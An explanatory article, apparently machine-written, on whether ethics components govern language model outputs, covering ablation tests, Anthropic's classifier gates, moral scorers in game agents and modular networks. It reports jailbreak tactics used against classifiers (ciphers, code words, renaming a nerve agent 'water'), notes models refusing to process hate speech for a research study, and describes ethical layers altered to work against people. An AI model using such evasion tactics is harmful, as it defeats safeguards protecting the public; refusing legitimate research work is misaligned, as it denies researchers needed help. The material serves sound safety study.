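# Does an ethics component or a consensus of modules inside a language model govern its outputs?

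## What would it mean for an ethics component to govern a model's outputs?

An ethics component is a part of an AI system whose stated job is to judge whether an answer or an action is morally acceptable. Designers have proposed such components for language models, usually claiming that they keep the system's answers within ethical bounds. Some are built-in modules that reason about morality before the system acts. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture, GRACE, in which a "Moral Module" works out which types of action are permissible and passes the list to the module that chooses what to do. Other ethics components are verifiers that check each output. GRACE also includes one of these, a "Guard" that can reject a proposed action and send the choice back. Other designs divide the job among several modules whose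 judgments must be reconciled. *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2024) combines a language model that generates text with one component that sets ethical guardrails and another that contests how they apply in context. Chang compares this arrangement to the branches of a government, which is looser than a rule that every module must agree.

Builders often cite a system's design as evidence that its ethics component governs its outputs. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) presents a system for steering household energy use in which an evaluation module beside the main pipeline is said to enforce ethical compliance "structurally". Its evidence is a survey in which architects rated how well the design met its requirements, at 4.62 out of 5 on average. These ratings record opinions of the design and don't show whether the system would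 have sent different messages with the module switched off. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, which has two proof-of-concept implementations but still needs an empirical evaluation.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of rounds. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces a recipe, one token at a time, so a "decision" to refuse is something an observer infers from the finished text.

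A language model is a stack of layers. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 of them. Each token enters its stack as a list of 2,048 numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers and passes the result on. The model's weights, about 1.5 billion numbers that stay fixed once training ends, determine what each layer computes. Activations are the numbers the layers produce for a particular text. A neuron is a single unit in a layer whose activation researchers can follow. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward block. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes attention as giving more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next token. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. The code contains no moral rules. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, and if some part of the network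 ends up dealing with ethics, researchers have to find it.

In an ordinary ("dense") model every token passes through the same feed-forward block. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that scores the experts for each token and selects the few with the highest scores. The output of the block is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

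Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $S(x)$ is the set of experts that the router selects, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. If the router selects two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the block returns 0.7 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's, and the other experts contribute nothing for that token. Mixtral 8x7B, the model that *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) examines, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Nobody assigns the experts specialities, despite the name. The router and the experts learn together, often with an extra training term that pushes the router to use all the experts about equally.

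Researchers can examine such a system in two ways. A behavioural evaluation looks only at what the system says or does on chosen inputs, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. In an ablation, the researcher removes a part of the system, or replaces its activity with zeros or an average, and measures how the output changes. The part can be as large as a module or as small as one direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern across the model's internal numbers. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early example in which Elazar and colleagues located the direction that carried a feature, deleted it, and used the drop in the model's performance to estimate how much the model had relied on it. They needed the deletion because a feature can be perfectly readable in the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

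### Separation, specialisation and control

Saying that a system has an ethics module can mean that the module exists as a separate part, that it alone does the system's ethical reasoning, or that the system's decisions depend on it. These are different claims, but people regularly offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Structural separation means that a part has its own weights, code or prompt. Anyone with access to the system can check for it, but it is a weak requirement. *EthicMind* (2026) describes a dialogue system with a risk and emotion analyser, a strategy planner and a response generator. All three are prompts to the same language model, with no additional training. The analyser is a separate part because an engineer could delete its prompt, but any moral knowledge it uses is in the same weights that generate the reply.

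A part of a model is functionally specialised if it does a kind of work that the other parts do not. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral specialisation in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. The test used 240 pairs of similar sentences, one morally loaded and one neutral, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each expert, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the expert's output which kind of sentence the model was given. If only a few experts handled morality, their probes should have done well and the rest should have scored close to 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 scored above 75 per cent, and the lowest score in layer 14 was 84 per cent. Routing also differed little between the two kinds of sentence, with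 no expert's average routing probability changing by more than 1.8 percentage points.

That is separation without specialisation, though only in one small model that had received no instruction training. A probe on sentences of this kind may also pick up charged vocabulary more than anything like moral judgement, a limitation that *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes for the same set of pairs. But the probes would have shown it if even information about vocabulary had been concentrated in particular experts.

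A module can be separate and specialised without governing a model's outputs. For example, a module might do nothing except score draft answers for harm, and do so accurately, but have no effect on the outputs because its scores go to a log file that no other part of the system reads. This situation is harder to spot inside a neural network because there is no wiring diagram to consult.

People take different risks after a loss they have locked in (a "realised" loss) than after one that is still only on paper. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, represents that distinction and acts on it when gambling. Walsh and Barkett averaged the activations at layer 18 over 756 matched pairs of prompts and subtracted the "paper" average from the "realised" average. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new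 material. They then pushed the activations along that direction, at four strengths towards "realised" and one towards "paper", while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength, and the mean rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed towards "realised" or "paper".

The null result may mean only that the intervention barely changed what the model represented, and so could hardly have changed the wagers. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether a scenario was realised or on paper, a similar intervention raised the share of "realised" answers only from 14 to about 20 per cent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a comparable failure, in which edits to a highly readable representation did not reliably steer agents in a simple grid world. There too, other interventions might have worked.

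*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a better comparison, because the same method worked on one representation and failed on another within a single model. It examined two quantities readable in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct: the model's surprise at the text, and the entropy of its output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Steering the representation of surprise moved the actual output entropy by roughly the intended amount. Steering the representation of entropy across a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy) moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats, whereas a representation in full control would have moved it by about 0.93. Weak steering is an unlikely explanation for this failure, since steering surprise worked. Neither quantity has its own module, so a representation can control a model's output without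 being structurally separate.

### Control as a difference in decisions

An ethics component governs a model's outputs when the whole system's decisions, such as answering or refusing, causally depend on the component's verdicts, in the claimed direction and across the claimed range of cases. Philosophers' standard tool for analyzing such claims is counterfactual dependence, which David Lewis made precise in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), an event *e* causally depends on a distinct event *c* if *e* would occur if *c* occurred, and would not occur if *c* did not. Here, *c* is the component's verdict and *e* is the system's decision.

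Applying the definition means comparing three runs on the same input: one with the component intact, one with it removed, and one with its verdict reversed. Suppose the component is a veto gate that sits between the model and the user and can block a reply based on the user's request. A user asks for a threatening letter, the verdict is "block", and the user gets a refusal. If the model still declines with the gate removed, the refusal did not depend on the gate. Another user asks for a birthday poem, the verdict is "allow", and the poem arrives. Removing the gate changes nothing here either, but forcing the verdict to "block" stops the poem. The gate can therefore stop a reply, even though the system would refuse the threatening letter without it. Both tests are needed because removing the gate would not reveal its power to stop replies, and only forcing it to block would lead a tester to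 overrate its importance.

Over a set of $n$ inputs, the decision-change rate is the share on which the decision differs:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[D(x_i) \neq D'(x_i)\right]$$

$D(x_i)$ is the decision on input $x_i$ with the component intact, $D'(x_i)$ is the decision after removal or forcing, and the bracketed term counts 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. If 40 decisions out of 1,000 change, $R$ is 0.04. (When the verdict and the output are both matters of degree, as with entropy above, the slope of one against the other does the same job.)

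$R$ means little unless we know the range of cases it was measured on. Suppose the 40 changed decisions are all harmful replies that the gate used to stop, and the other 960 requests were harmless. Then $R$ is tiny even though the gate decides every case it is meant to decide. On a test set of only harmless requests, removing the same gate would give an $R$ of zero. The range also includes the conditions under which the outputs depend on the gate. *Causation in biology* (2010) calls a causal relationship stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. A gate that decides the outcome for plainly worded English requests may not do so when a user rewords them, and claims about ethics modules are seldom restricted to plainly worded English.

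$R$ counts changes for the worse as well as changes for the better, so it also matters which way the decisions change. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a phase of training in which small language models perform below chance on a task with repeated names. One suspected cause was a direction in the activations that encodes whether a name has appeared before. Deleting that direction should have reduced the fault, but it consistently made the fault worse. Similarly, removing an ethics component might change many decisions and leave the system more cautious than before. $R$ would then be high, even though the result would refute the designer's account of what the component does.

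Testers have to change the component and leave everything else alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading is correlated with storms because atmospheric pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. In a language model, the word "bomb" in a request might raise an ethics score and trigger a refusal by separate routes. If testers swap the request for a harmless one, the high score and the refusal will both disappear, and the testers still won't know whether the score caused the refusal. To find out, they have to set the score directly and keep the request the same. Even then, the intervention can damage the replies in other ways. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, at one setting, 106 of 216 replies to one group of prompts lacked the two whole numbers that the task required. A careless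 tester would count such broken replies as changes in the model's judgment.

Because a language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, the same system can also decide differently on two identical runs. Lewis later widened his definition to cover outcomes that involve chance: *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower. A tester therefore needs to repeat each run and check whether the intervention changes more decisions than repetition alone does.

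Backup causes are a hard case for any definition of this type. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire because he sees the other shoot. The shot kills the dictator, who would have died anyway. Similarly, the gate that blocked the threatening letter may have been what stopped the reply, even though the model would have refused without it. Lewis handled such cases by tracing the chain of intermediate events, and on his account the gate could still count as a cause. But it would not count as governing the decision, because the decision didn't depend on it. People want to know whether an ethics component governs a system largely because they want to know what the system would do if the component failed or produced a different result. To predict that, they need to know whether the output depends on the component, and knowing which component acted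 first isn't enough.

### What an audit can measure

Many measurements of a language model do not test for this kind of dependence. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded one open model's internal activity on 54 moral prompts, using a tool that attaches an automatically written description to each neuron. They labelled a neuron as ethics-related when its description matched a fixed rule. They distinguish four things an audit might measure. Prevalence is how common ethics-related activity is among the activity the tool surfaces. Ranking is how high ethics-related activity stands when that activity is sorted by strength. Behaviour is what the model recommends and how much confidence it states. Causal contribution is whether the ethics-related activity produces the recommendation. Dasdan and colleagues measured the first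 three. They write that measuring causal contribution requires intervention, with the model's verdict as the outcome: ablation, clamping (holding an activation at a chosen value) or patching (copying in activations from another run).

The share of neurons with ethical descriptions, about 5 per cent in their data, does not show how large a part ethics plays in the model's answers. A few neurons could determine a decision, and a sound judgement about a medical dilemma may depend largely on neurons with medical descriptions, which the count leaves out. Even a high share would not settle the question, because a description covers what makes a neuron active and not what later layers do with the result.

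Ranking has a subtler form of the same weakness. A top-ranked neuron is strongly active, but its effect on the answer also depends on its outgoing weights, which may be close to zero or cancel against others. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that neuroscientists found a similar problem in brains, where the activity profiles of individual neurons often fail to explain how the system computes. Moral information may also be easiest to read in one part of a network but have most effect in another. Reblitz-Richardson found this pattern in an exploratory analysis of a model with 7 billion weights, but does not treat the finding as validated, because the locations shifted when the probes were retrained and the analysis had no check for specificity.

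Behaviour alone does not show what caused a model's answers, because different mechanisms can produce the same ones, although for many purposes behaviour is what people care about. In an example from He and colleagues, a mechanical cash register and an electronic one can both add up a bill, and the total on the receipt does not reveal which was used. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) notes that a model can produce safe outputs by suppressing keywords, repeating memorised refusals or avoiding the dilemma altogether. A system with a well-trained base model and an ethics module that has no effect would pass a behavioural evaluation as easily as one whose module governed its outputs. A causal test also measures behaviour, but compares it with behaviour in a second run in which the component has been altered.

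Dasdan and colleagues propose that the features carrying ethically relevant information should be causally responsible for the model's moral conclusions, and should remain so when the wording varies. A clearly labelled ethics module would not guarantee that a model meets this criterion, and a model with no dedicated ethics neurons could meet it through medical, legal and social representations spread across the network.

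## What happens when a separate ethics stage is removed from a working system?

An ethics stage outside the language model is the easiest component to test, because an engineer can switch it off and run the same requests again. The effect of removing it depends heavily on how the designer connected it to the rest of the system. A veto gate can block a request before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it, and the model cannot overrule the gate. A scorer lowers the value of actions it classifies as wrong, and the system then takes the action with the highest remaining value, so a valuable enough action can be chosen despite the penalty. An adviser only produces text, such as a moral analysis or a critique, which the model reads before it answers and can ignore.

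### Gates that block or reroute an answer

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a well-known gate, the "ethical governor," for armed military robots in the late 2000s, long before anyone attached a gate to a large language model. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action. If the action is lethal, the governor checks it against rules that programmers have written from the laws of war and the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if no rule forbids it and at least one rule requires it. The governor also weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military need. Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the design in simulation. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor blocks it from firing.

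This wiring guarantees that the robot holds its fire whenever the governor withholds permission, as long as the software has no other route to the weapon. It can't guarantee that the governor receives a correct description of the scene. If the sensors miss the cemetery, the governor applies the right rules to the wrong facts. Every gate has this limit, which a short formula makes precise:

$$P(\text{harm released}) = P(\text{harmful answer}) \times P(\text{gate misses it} \mid \text{harmful answer})$$

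The first term depends on the model and the second on the gate. The wiring only ensures that the system releases no output when the gate detects the harm.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures that can be used to calculate both terms. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a gate made of two classifiers, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the model's output. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. It calls this list a constitution. It then used Claude to generate thousands of examples of each kind of content and trained the classifiers on them.

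To test the gate, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a forbidden request to get it past a model's training, and ran them against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. The first term of the formula is therefore 0.86 and the second is about 0.05 (0.044 divided by 0.86). Removing the gate changed at least 81.6 per cent of the decisions on this set, nearly always in the direction its designers claimed.

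Few ethics components have evidence this direct. Anthropic filled the test set with some of the most effective attacks available, so the 86 per cent does not mean that Claude would usually help someone make a chemical weapon. The separate ethics stage had little effect on ordinary users. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent.

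Human attackers found gaps that did not show up in the automated test. In an earlier trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that extracts answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result cannot be assumed to hold for the version with the low refusal rate. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people attacked a guarded model. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included writing in cipher and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". The gate still controlled what those users received, but it let the answers through because it did not detect that they were forbidden.

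*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that handles such disguises better. The original gate judged the request and the answer separately, so an answer about "food flavourings" looked harmless even when the user had defined the phrase as code for chemical reagents. The new classifier evaluates both sides of the conversation together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this change cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50 per cent more computation. To reduce that, the engineers added a much lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the stronger stage.

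The low-compute check is a linear probe on Claude's own activations. Unlike a probe used only for research, it can affect the output, because a strong reading sends the exchange for review and the review can stop the answer. This gives the representation an influence on the output that it may not have had through Claude's own processing alone.

Attackers spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. During a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, and Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.0. All these figures come from the developer. The main measure in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, also compares four versions of the gate with one another. It is a good guide to which version is better, but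 the 2025 comparison with and without the gate tests more directly what the gate contributes.

Some current gates send a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and web pages. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, flagged requests for hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the user which model answered. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who use the model through its API have to set up switching themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar routing of risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a gate on the company's newer cybersecurity models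 that acts on the customer as well as the request. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it may limit the customer's access to the model while it reviews the case.

A handover guarantees less than a block. It keeps the strongest model from answering, but the user may still get an answer from the second model, and the safety of that answer depends on the second model's training and any gates around it. To measure the effect of removing the gate, a tester also has to record which model answered. A tester who recorded only whether the user got an answer might find no change, even though every flagged request had moved from one model to another.

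A gate of this kind can also serve purposes other than ethics. Fable's classifiers also catch attempts to copy the model's abilities and some technical work on building large AI models. The system handles these detections much as it handles one involving a biological weapon.

Anthropic altered one of these gates in August 2026. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers had caught almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology handovers by about 85 per cent in the company's own testing. The new rules therefore changed which model answered most of the questions the gate had been catching. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests,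 but the announcement doesn't report how many it misses.

Outsiders can rarely test a system with its gate off. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Only the developer could show them what the model would have done without the gate.

### Scores that steer the choice of action

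A scorer intervenes earlier than an output gate, while the system is still choosing between actions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built one for software agents that play text adventure games, in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). These agents learn by trial and error. They try actions, collect points and build up an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how many points will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled the morally significant actions in 25 games and gave the agents an "artificial conscience", a separate language model that had learned to recognise immoral acts from short descriptions. The conscience adjusts the estimate before the agent chooses:

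$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbf{1}\left[c(s,a) > \tau\right]$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the conscience's score for how immoral the action looks, $\tau$ is the threshold above which a penalty applies, and $\gamma$ is the size of that penalty. Suppose an agent expects 6 points from stealing a lantern and 4 from opening a door. With a penalty of 10, the theft falls to −4 and the agent opens the door. With a penalty of 1, the theft is still worth 5 and the agent steals the lantern. A scorer therefore blocks actions as a gate would only if its penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain. If the conscience penalizes every available action, the penalties cancel out and the agent chooses exactly as it would have without a conscience.

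Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents with the conscience behaved less immorally than agents without it and got about as far in the games. The second finding is limited because agents of that generation completed only a small part of most games and had few points to lose. An ideal conscience, which used the researchers' own labels instead of a model's predictions, reduced immoral behaviour further, so some of the remaining bad conduct came from the model's prediction errors rather than the conscience's place in the system.

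Two years later, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a larger set of 134 story games, in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). They labelled the choices in each game for harm, deception and the pursuit of power. An artificial conscience again reduced harmful choices, but the agents also scored fewer points, since many of these stories reward ruthlessness.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Dena Mujtaba and colleagues use the same games. They leave a trained agent unchanged and mix its preferences with those of moral classifiers only when it plays, so a tester can vary the classifiers' influence and hold everything else about the agent fixed. Varying the influence in steps is more informative than removal alone, because it shows how much the agent's conduct improves with each increase and how many points it loses.

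In trials reported in 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues in Bristol tested the same arrangement on a small wheeled robot. Before moving, the robot simulated each possible action and estimated what would happen to itself and to a second robot, which stood in for a person heading towards a hole. Actions that left the "person" in danger scored badly. With one "person" to protect, the robot reliably drove across and intercepted it. With two, it often lost time switching between them, and in 14 of 33 trials both ended up in the hole. The scoring stage controlled the robot in both settings, but its rule for choosing whom to help failed in the harder one.

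Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then deliberately altered such a stage in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). Their robot helped a person in a simple game by predicting the outcome of the person's choice and stepping in when that outcome was bad. One small change to how the ethical layer valued outcomes made the robot compete with the person, and another made it work against them. The layer has to predict what is good for people in order to help them, and the same predictions are just as useful for harming them.

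The experiment comes close to reversing only the ethical layer's verdict and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The robot's behaviour also reversed, which is good evidence that the layer governed it. This is also a reason for caution about who can edit the layer, because the influence that allows it to help people also allows tampering to harm them.

### Advice written into the prompt

Many ethics stages for language models only add advice to the model's input before it answers, partly because this can be as simple as one more prompt to the same model. The model's weights determine whether the advice changes the answer, just as they determine whether the model's own written reasoning does.

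In Chang's three-branch framework, a language model writes a text, and a component called DIKE estimates which emotions the text expresses and places it on a scale of behaviour, such as one from despair to joy. If the text falls outside the range an administrator has marked as acceptable, DIKE proposes changes, and a second component, ERIS, argues against them from the point of view of a particular culture or context. The system then rewrites the text as the two have agreed, or passes the case to human moderators if they can't agree. *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on DIKE, describes the component as a "consultative layer". The three-branch framework gives DIKE more power by letting it revise a text without going back to the model that wrote it.

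The length of the debate does not depend on its content. In Chang's procedure, both sides start at a "contentiousness" of 90 per cent, and that number is divided by 1.2 before each round until it drops below 10 per cent. With those settings, the two sides exchange 12 rounds of rebuttals and are prompted to take a steadily more conciliatory tone. Agreement at the end may therefore result as much from the instructions as from the arguments.

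None of Chang's three pilot studies removes DIKE or ERIS to see how the resulting texts differ. One measures how accurately DIKE classifies the emotional tone of 24 love letters. DIKE beat a plain prompt to GPT-4 by 11.3 percentage points, a difference of about three letters. The correct answers were averages of ratings by five students, Gemini and GPT-4, so GPT-4 was scored partly against its own ratings.

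Chang had planned to use hate speech but switched to love letters because Gemini and GPT-4 consistently refused to process it. In this small way, the language models, which form the "executive" branch, determined which texts the ethics components in the other branches could work on.

*EthicMind* does include a removal experiment. At each turn, the system's analyser sorts the conversation into one of six categories of ethical risk, summarises the user's emotional state and writes "Rules of Thumb", which are short pieces of moral guidance for the case. The planner and the generator both use this analysis. Deng, Li and colleagues, who built the system, removed the emotion analysis, the rules and the planner one at a time, using three different language models. They write that removing the planner caused the largest and most widespread drops, but their results table does not support this. Removing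 the emotion analysis lowered the overall score most in two of the models, while removing the planner had the largest effect only in the smallest, Llama-3-8B.

For an ethics component, the more relevant figure is the score for ethical guidance alone:

| Underlying model | Model alone | Full EthicMind | Without emotion analysis | Without Rules of Thumb | Without planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
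| GPT-4o | 6.83 | 7.31 | 6.98 | 6.82 | 6.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.56 | 6.67 | 6.57 | 5.92 | 6.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.84 | 7.03 | 7.06 | 6.58 | 6.94 |

Removing the Rules of Thumb hurt ethical guidance the most in all three models, as expected if the rules are what make the replies ethical. Without its rules, the system did about as well as the plain model with GPT-4o and clearly worse with the two Llama models. The remaining stages apparently pull the Llama replies away from moral guidance, and the rules more than make up for it. The empathy scores fit this reading, since they rose in both Llama models when the rules were removed. The ablation alone doesn't show how much the system improves on the plain model, since removing the rules lowered Llama-3-8B's ethical guidance score by 0.75 points, but adding all of EthicMind to the plain model raised it by only 0.11.

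Extra computation might explain part of EthicMind's advantage over a plain model. EthicMind makes three model calls per turn and the plain model makes one. With GPT-4o, EthicMind processes about 1,571 tokens per turn, compared with 205 for the plain model. The study has no baseline that uses the same amount of computation across three calls without the ethical content. Removing the rules is a fairer test in this respect, because a single call produces both the rules and the emotion summary, so the number of calls need not change. However, removing them gives the generator less input, and the replies became slightly shorter, which may have influenced the scoring.

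GPT-4o did that scoring, including for the version of EthicMind built on GPT-4o. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with it on the main comparison. Three human annotators also preferred EthicMind to the plain model in 53 to 70 per cent of comparisons, depending on the underlying model. They judged only the full system, so the evidence about individual components comes from a language model's scores, which often differ by about a tenth of a point between versions.

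Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, tested components that keep an agent consistent with a moral theory. Their system stages debates for students between agents that represent philosophers, such as Kant and Aquinas against Mill and Bentham. Each agent looks up passages, and an identity module deletes any that conflict with the philosopher's core beliefs. A second module supplies a list of weaknesses in the opposing school. The identity module keeps the deleted passages out of the prompt, but it doesn't change what the model learned about Mill in training.

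The ablation compared four versions of the system on two prompts, for a total of eight debates. A turn counted as faithful to its philosopher if it contained at least two keywords from a list, such as "duty" and "categorical imperative" for Kant. By that measure, 51 per cent of turns were faithful without either module, 90 per cent with the identity module, 79 per cent with the opponent module and 100 per cent with both. Every version had perfect coherence scores, so those scores could not show any difference between versions.

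A module that puts a philosopher's core beliefs into the prompt is bound to include some of the keywords, and an agent can mention duty without reasoning from it. The opponent module also raised loyalty by 28 percentage points, although that was not its purpose. Extra text might help regardless of its content, and no version of the system received the same amount of neutral text as a check. The test concerns how the agents argue, and nobody measured whether the modules change what an agent would do about the runaway trolley they discuss.

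A module's contribution can also change when another module is removed. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents, each run by a language model, that divide up work over 30 rounds. Each agent has an empathy module that rates how the others have behaved and an ethics module that turns the ratings into moral approval or disapproval. Both modules feed a record of how closely the agent identifies with each of its neighbours, and that record influences its decisions. Ji and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly each module's output was associated with the record.

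With GPT-4o-mini, the ethics module had an estimated effect of −0.002 in the complete system, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Ji and colleagues removed the empathy module, the estimate for the ethics module rose to 0.498. They interpret this as compensation, with the ethics module taking over the empathy module's role. If so, testing only the complete system would have missed that the ethics module matters when another module fails. However, the increase could also come from the regression itself. The ethics module uses the empathy module's ratings, so their outputs overlap, and a regression may attribute their shared influence to one of them even if the agents' processing stays the same.

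Ji and colleagues also claim that the two modules make distinct contributions, because removing one leaves the other's influence intact. Their figures only partly support this. When they removed the ethics module, the empathy module's estimated effect fell from 0.748 to 0.170 with DeepSeek-V3, from 2.216 to −0.127 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.069 to −0.022 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The empathy module seems to affect the record partly through the ethics module, so removing the ethics module reduces the influence of both.

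The agents' behaviour is better evidence than the regressions because Ji and colleagues computed most of it directly from the simulation's logs, without a language model as judge. In the DeepSeek runs, 56 per cent of the agents' work proposals concerned their own labour. The share was 62 per cent without the empathy module and 51 per cent without the ethics module, but it rose to 86 per cent when the researchers removed both modules and the identity record. That pattern suggests that these components are redundant with one another. The figures reported for GPT-4o-mini can't count as a second confirmation, because they are identical to DeepSeek's on many measures, which is implausible for two different models and which the paper doesn't explain. With Gemini the share rose only from 33.8 to 37.6 per cent. The stripped-down agents also had fewer processing steps and less text to work from. The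 study didn't control for this, so the DeepSeek result could reflect the loss of the extra processing as much as the loss of empathy or ethics.

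## Does dividing a network into modules make each module do its named job?

The ethics stages in the previous section were separate pieces of software, and their builders could write down what each was meant to do. Other designs put the modules inside a single neural network. The designer chooses the number of modules and how they connect, but training sets the weights, so a module called "ethics" may end up doing something else. Most tests of whether modules do their named jobs have used digits, pictures and languages instead of ethics, because testers need to know the correct output for each module.

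### Two sub-networks and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied a network close to the smallest that could have modules. It has two sub-networks of 100 neurons, and each receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity (odd or even). An obvious way to share the work is for each sub-network to recognise its own digit and pass on only the digit's parity, which takes a single bit.

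Every neuron connects to all the others in its own sub-network. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the sub-networks, from one in each direction up to all 10,000. They measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, $Q$, which compares the connections inside modules with the number expected if someone shuffled the same connections at random. For this network it comes to

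$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

$Q$ is 0 when every cross-connection exists and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are none.

Specialisation is harder to measure, and Béna and Goodman used three methods because they found none fully satisfactory alone. First, they passed each sub-network's output through only five neurons and retrained just the last step, to see whether the sub-network could identify its own digit better than the other digit. Second, they searched for the 5 per cent of the weights that best recognised a given digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network. Third, they measured how similar a sub-network's activity remained when only the other sub-network's digit changed.

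At $Q = 0.35$, the sub-networks showed little or no specialisation. The formula gives a $p$ of about 0.18 for that value, so more than four-fifths of the possible cross-connections were missing, yet both sub-networks still processed both digits. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. On the measure based on weights, it rose earlier, but only slightly until $Q$ was around 0.4.

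Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because the task needs only one bit to cross between the sub-networks. A task that needed more communication might behave differently, and we can't infer a threshold for language models from 200 neurons. But the experiment does show that a network can be wired as two clear modules without dividing the work between them. Modules inside a language model also usually share a much wider channel, such as the 2,048 numbers per token in OLMo-2 1B.

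Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested the same idea on about 20,000 networks with up to 32 modules, using invented tasks made of separate rules. In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label, and the label determines which of several weighted sums of the numbers is the right answer. Each modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules, so each module could have handled one rule. The network's output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, as in a mixture of experts.

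Mittal and colleagues looked for two ways in which the division could fail. In collapse, some modules go unused while others cover several rules. One of their measures depends on the least used module:

$$C = 1 - R \, \min_m p(m)$$

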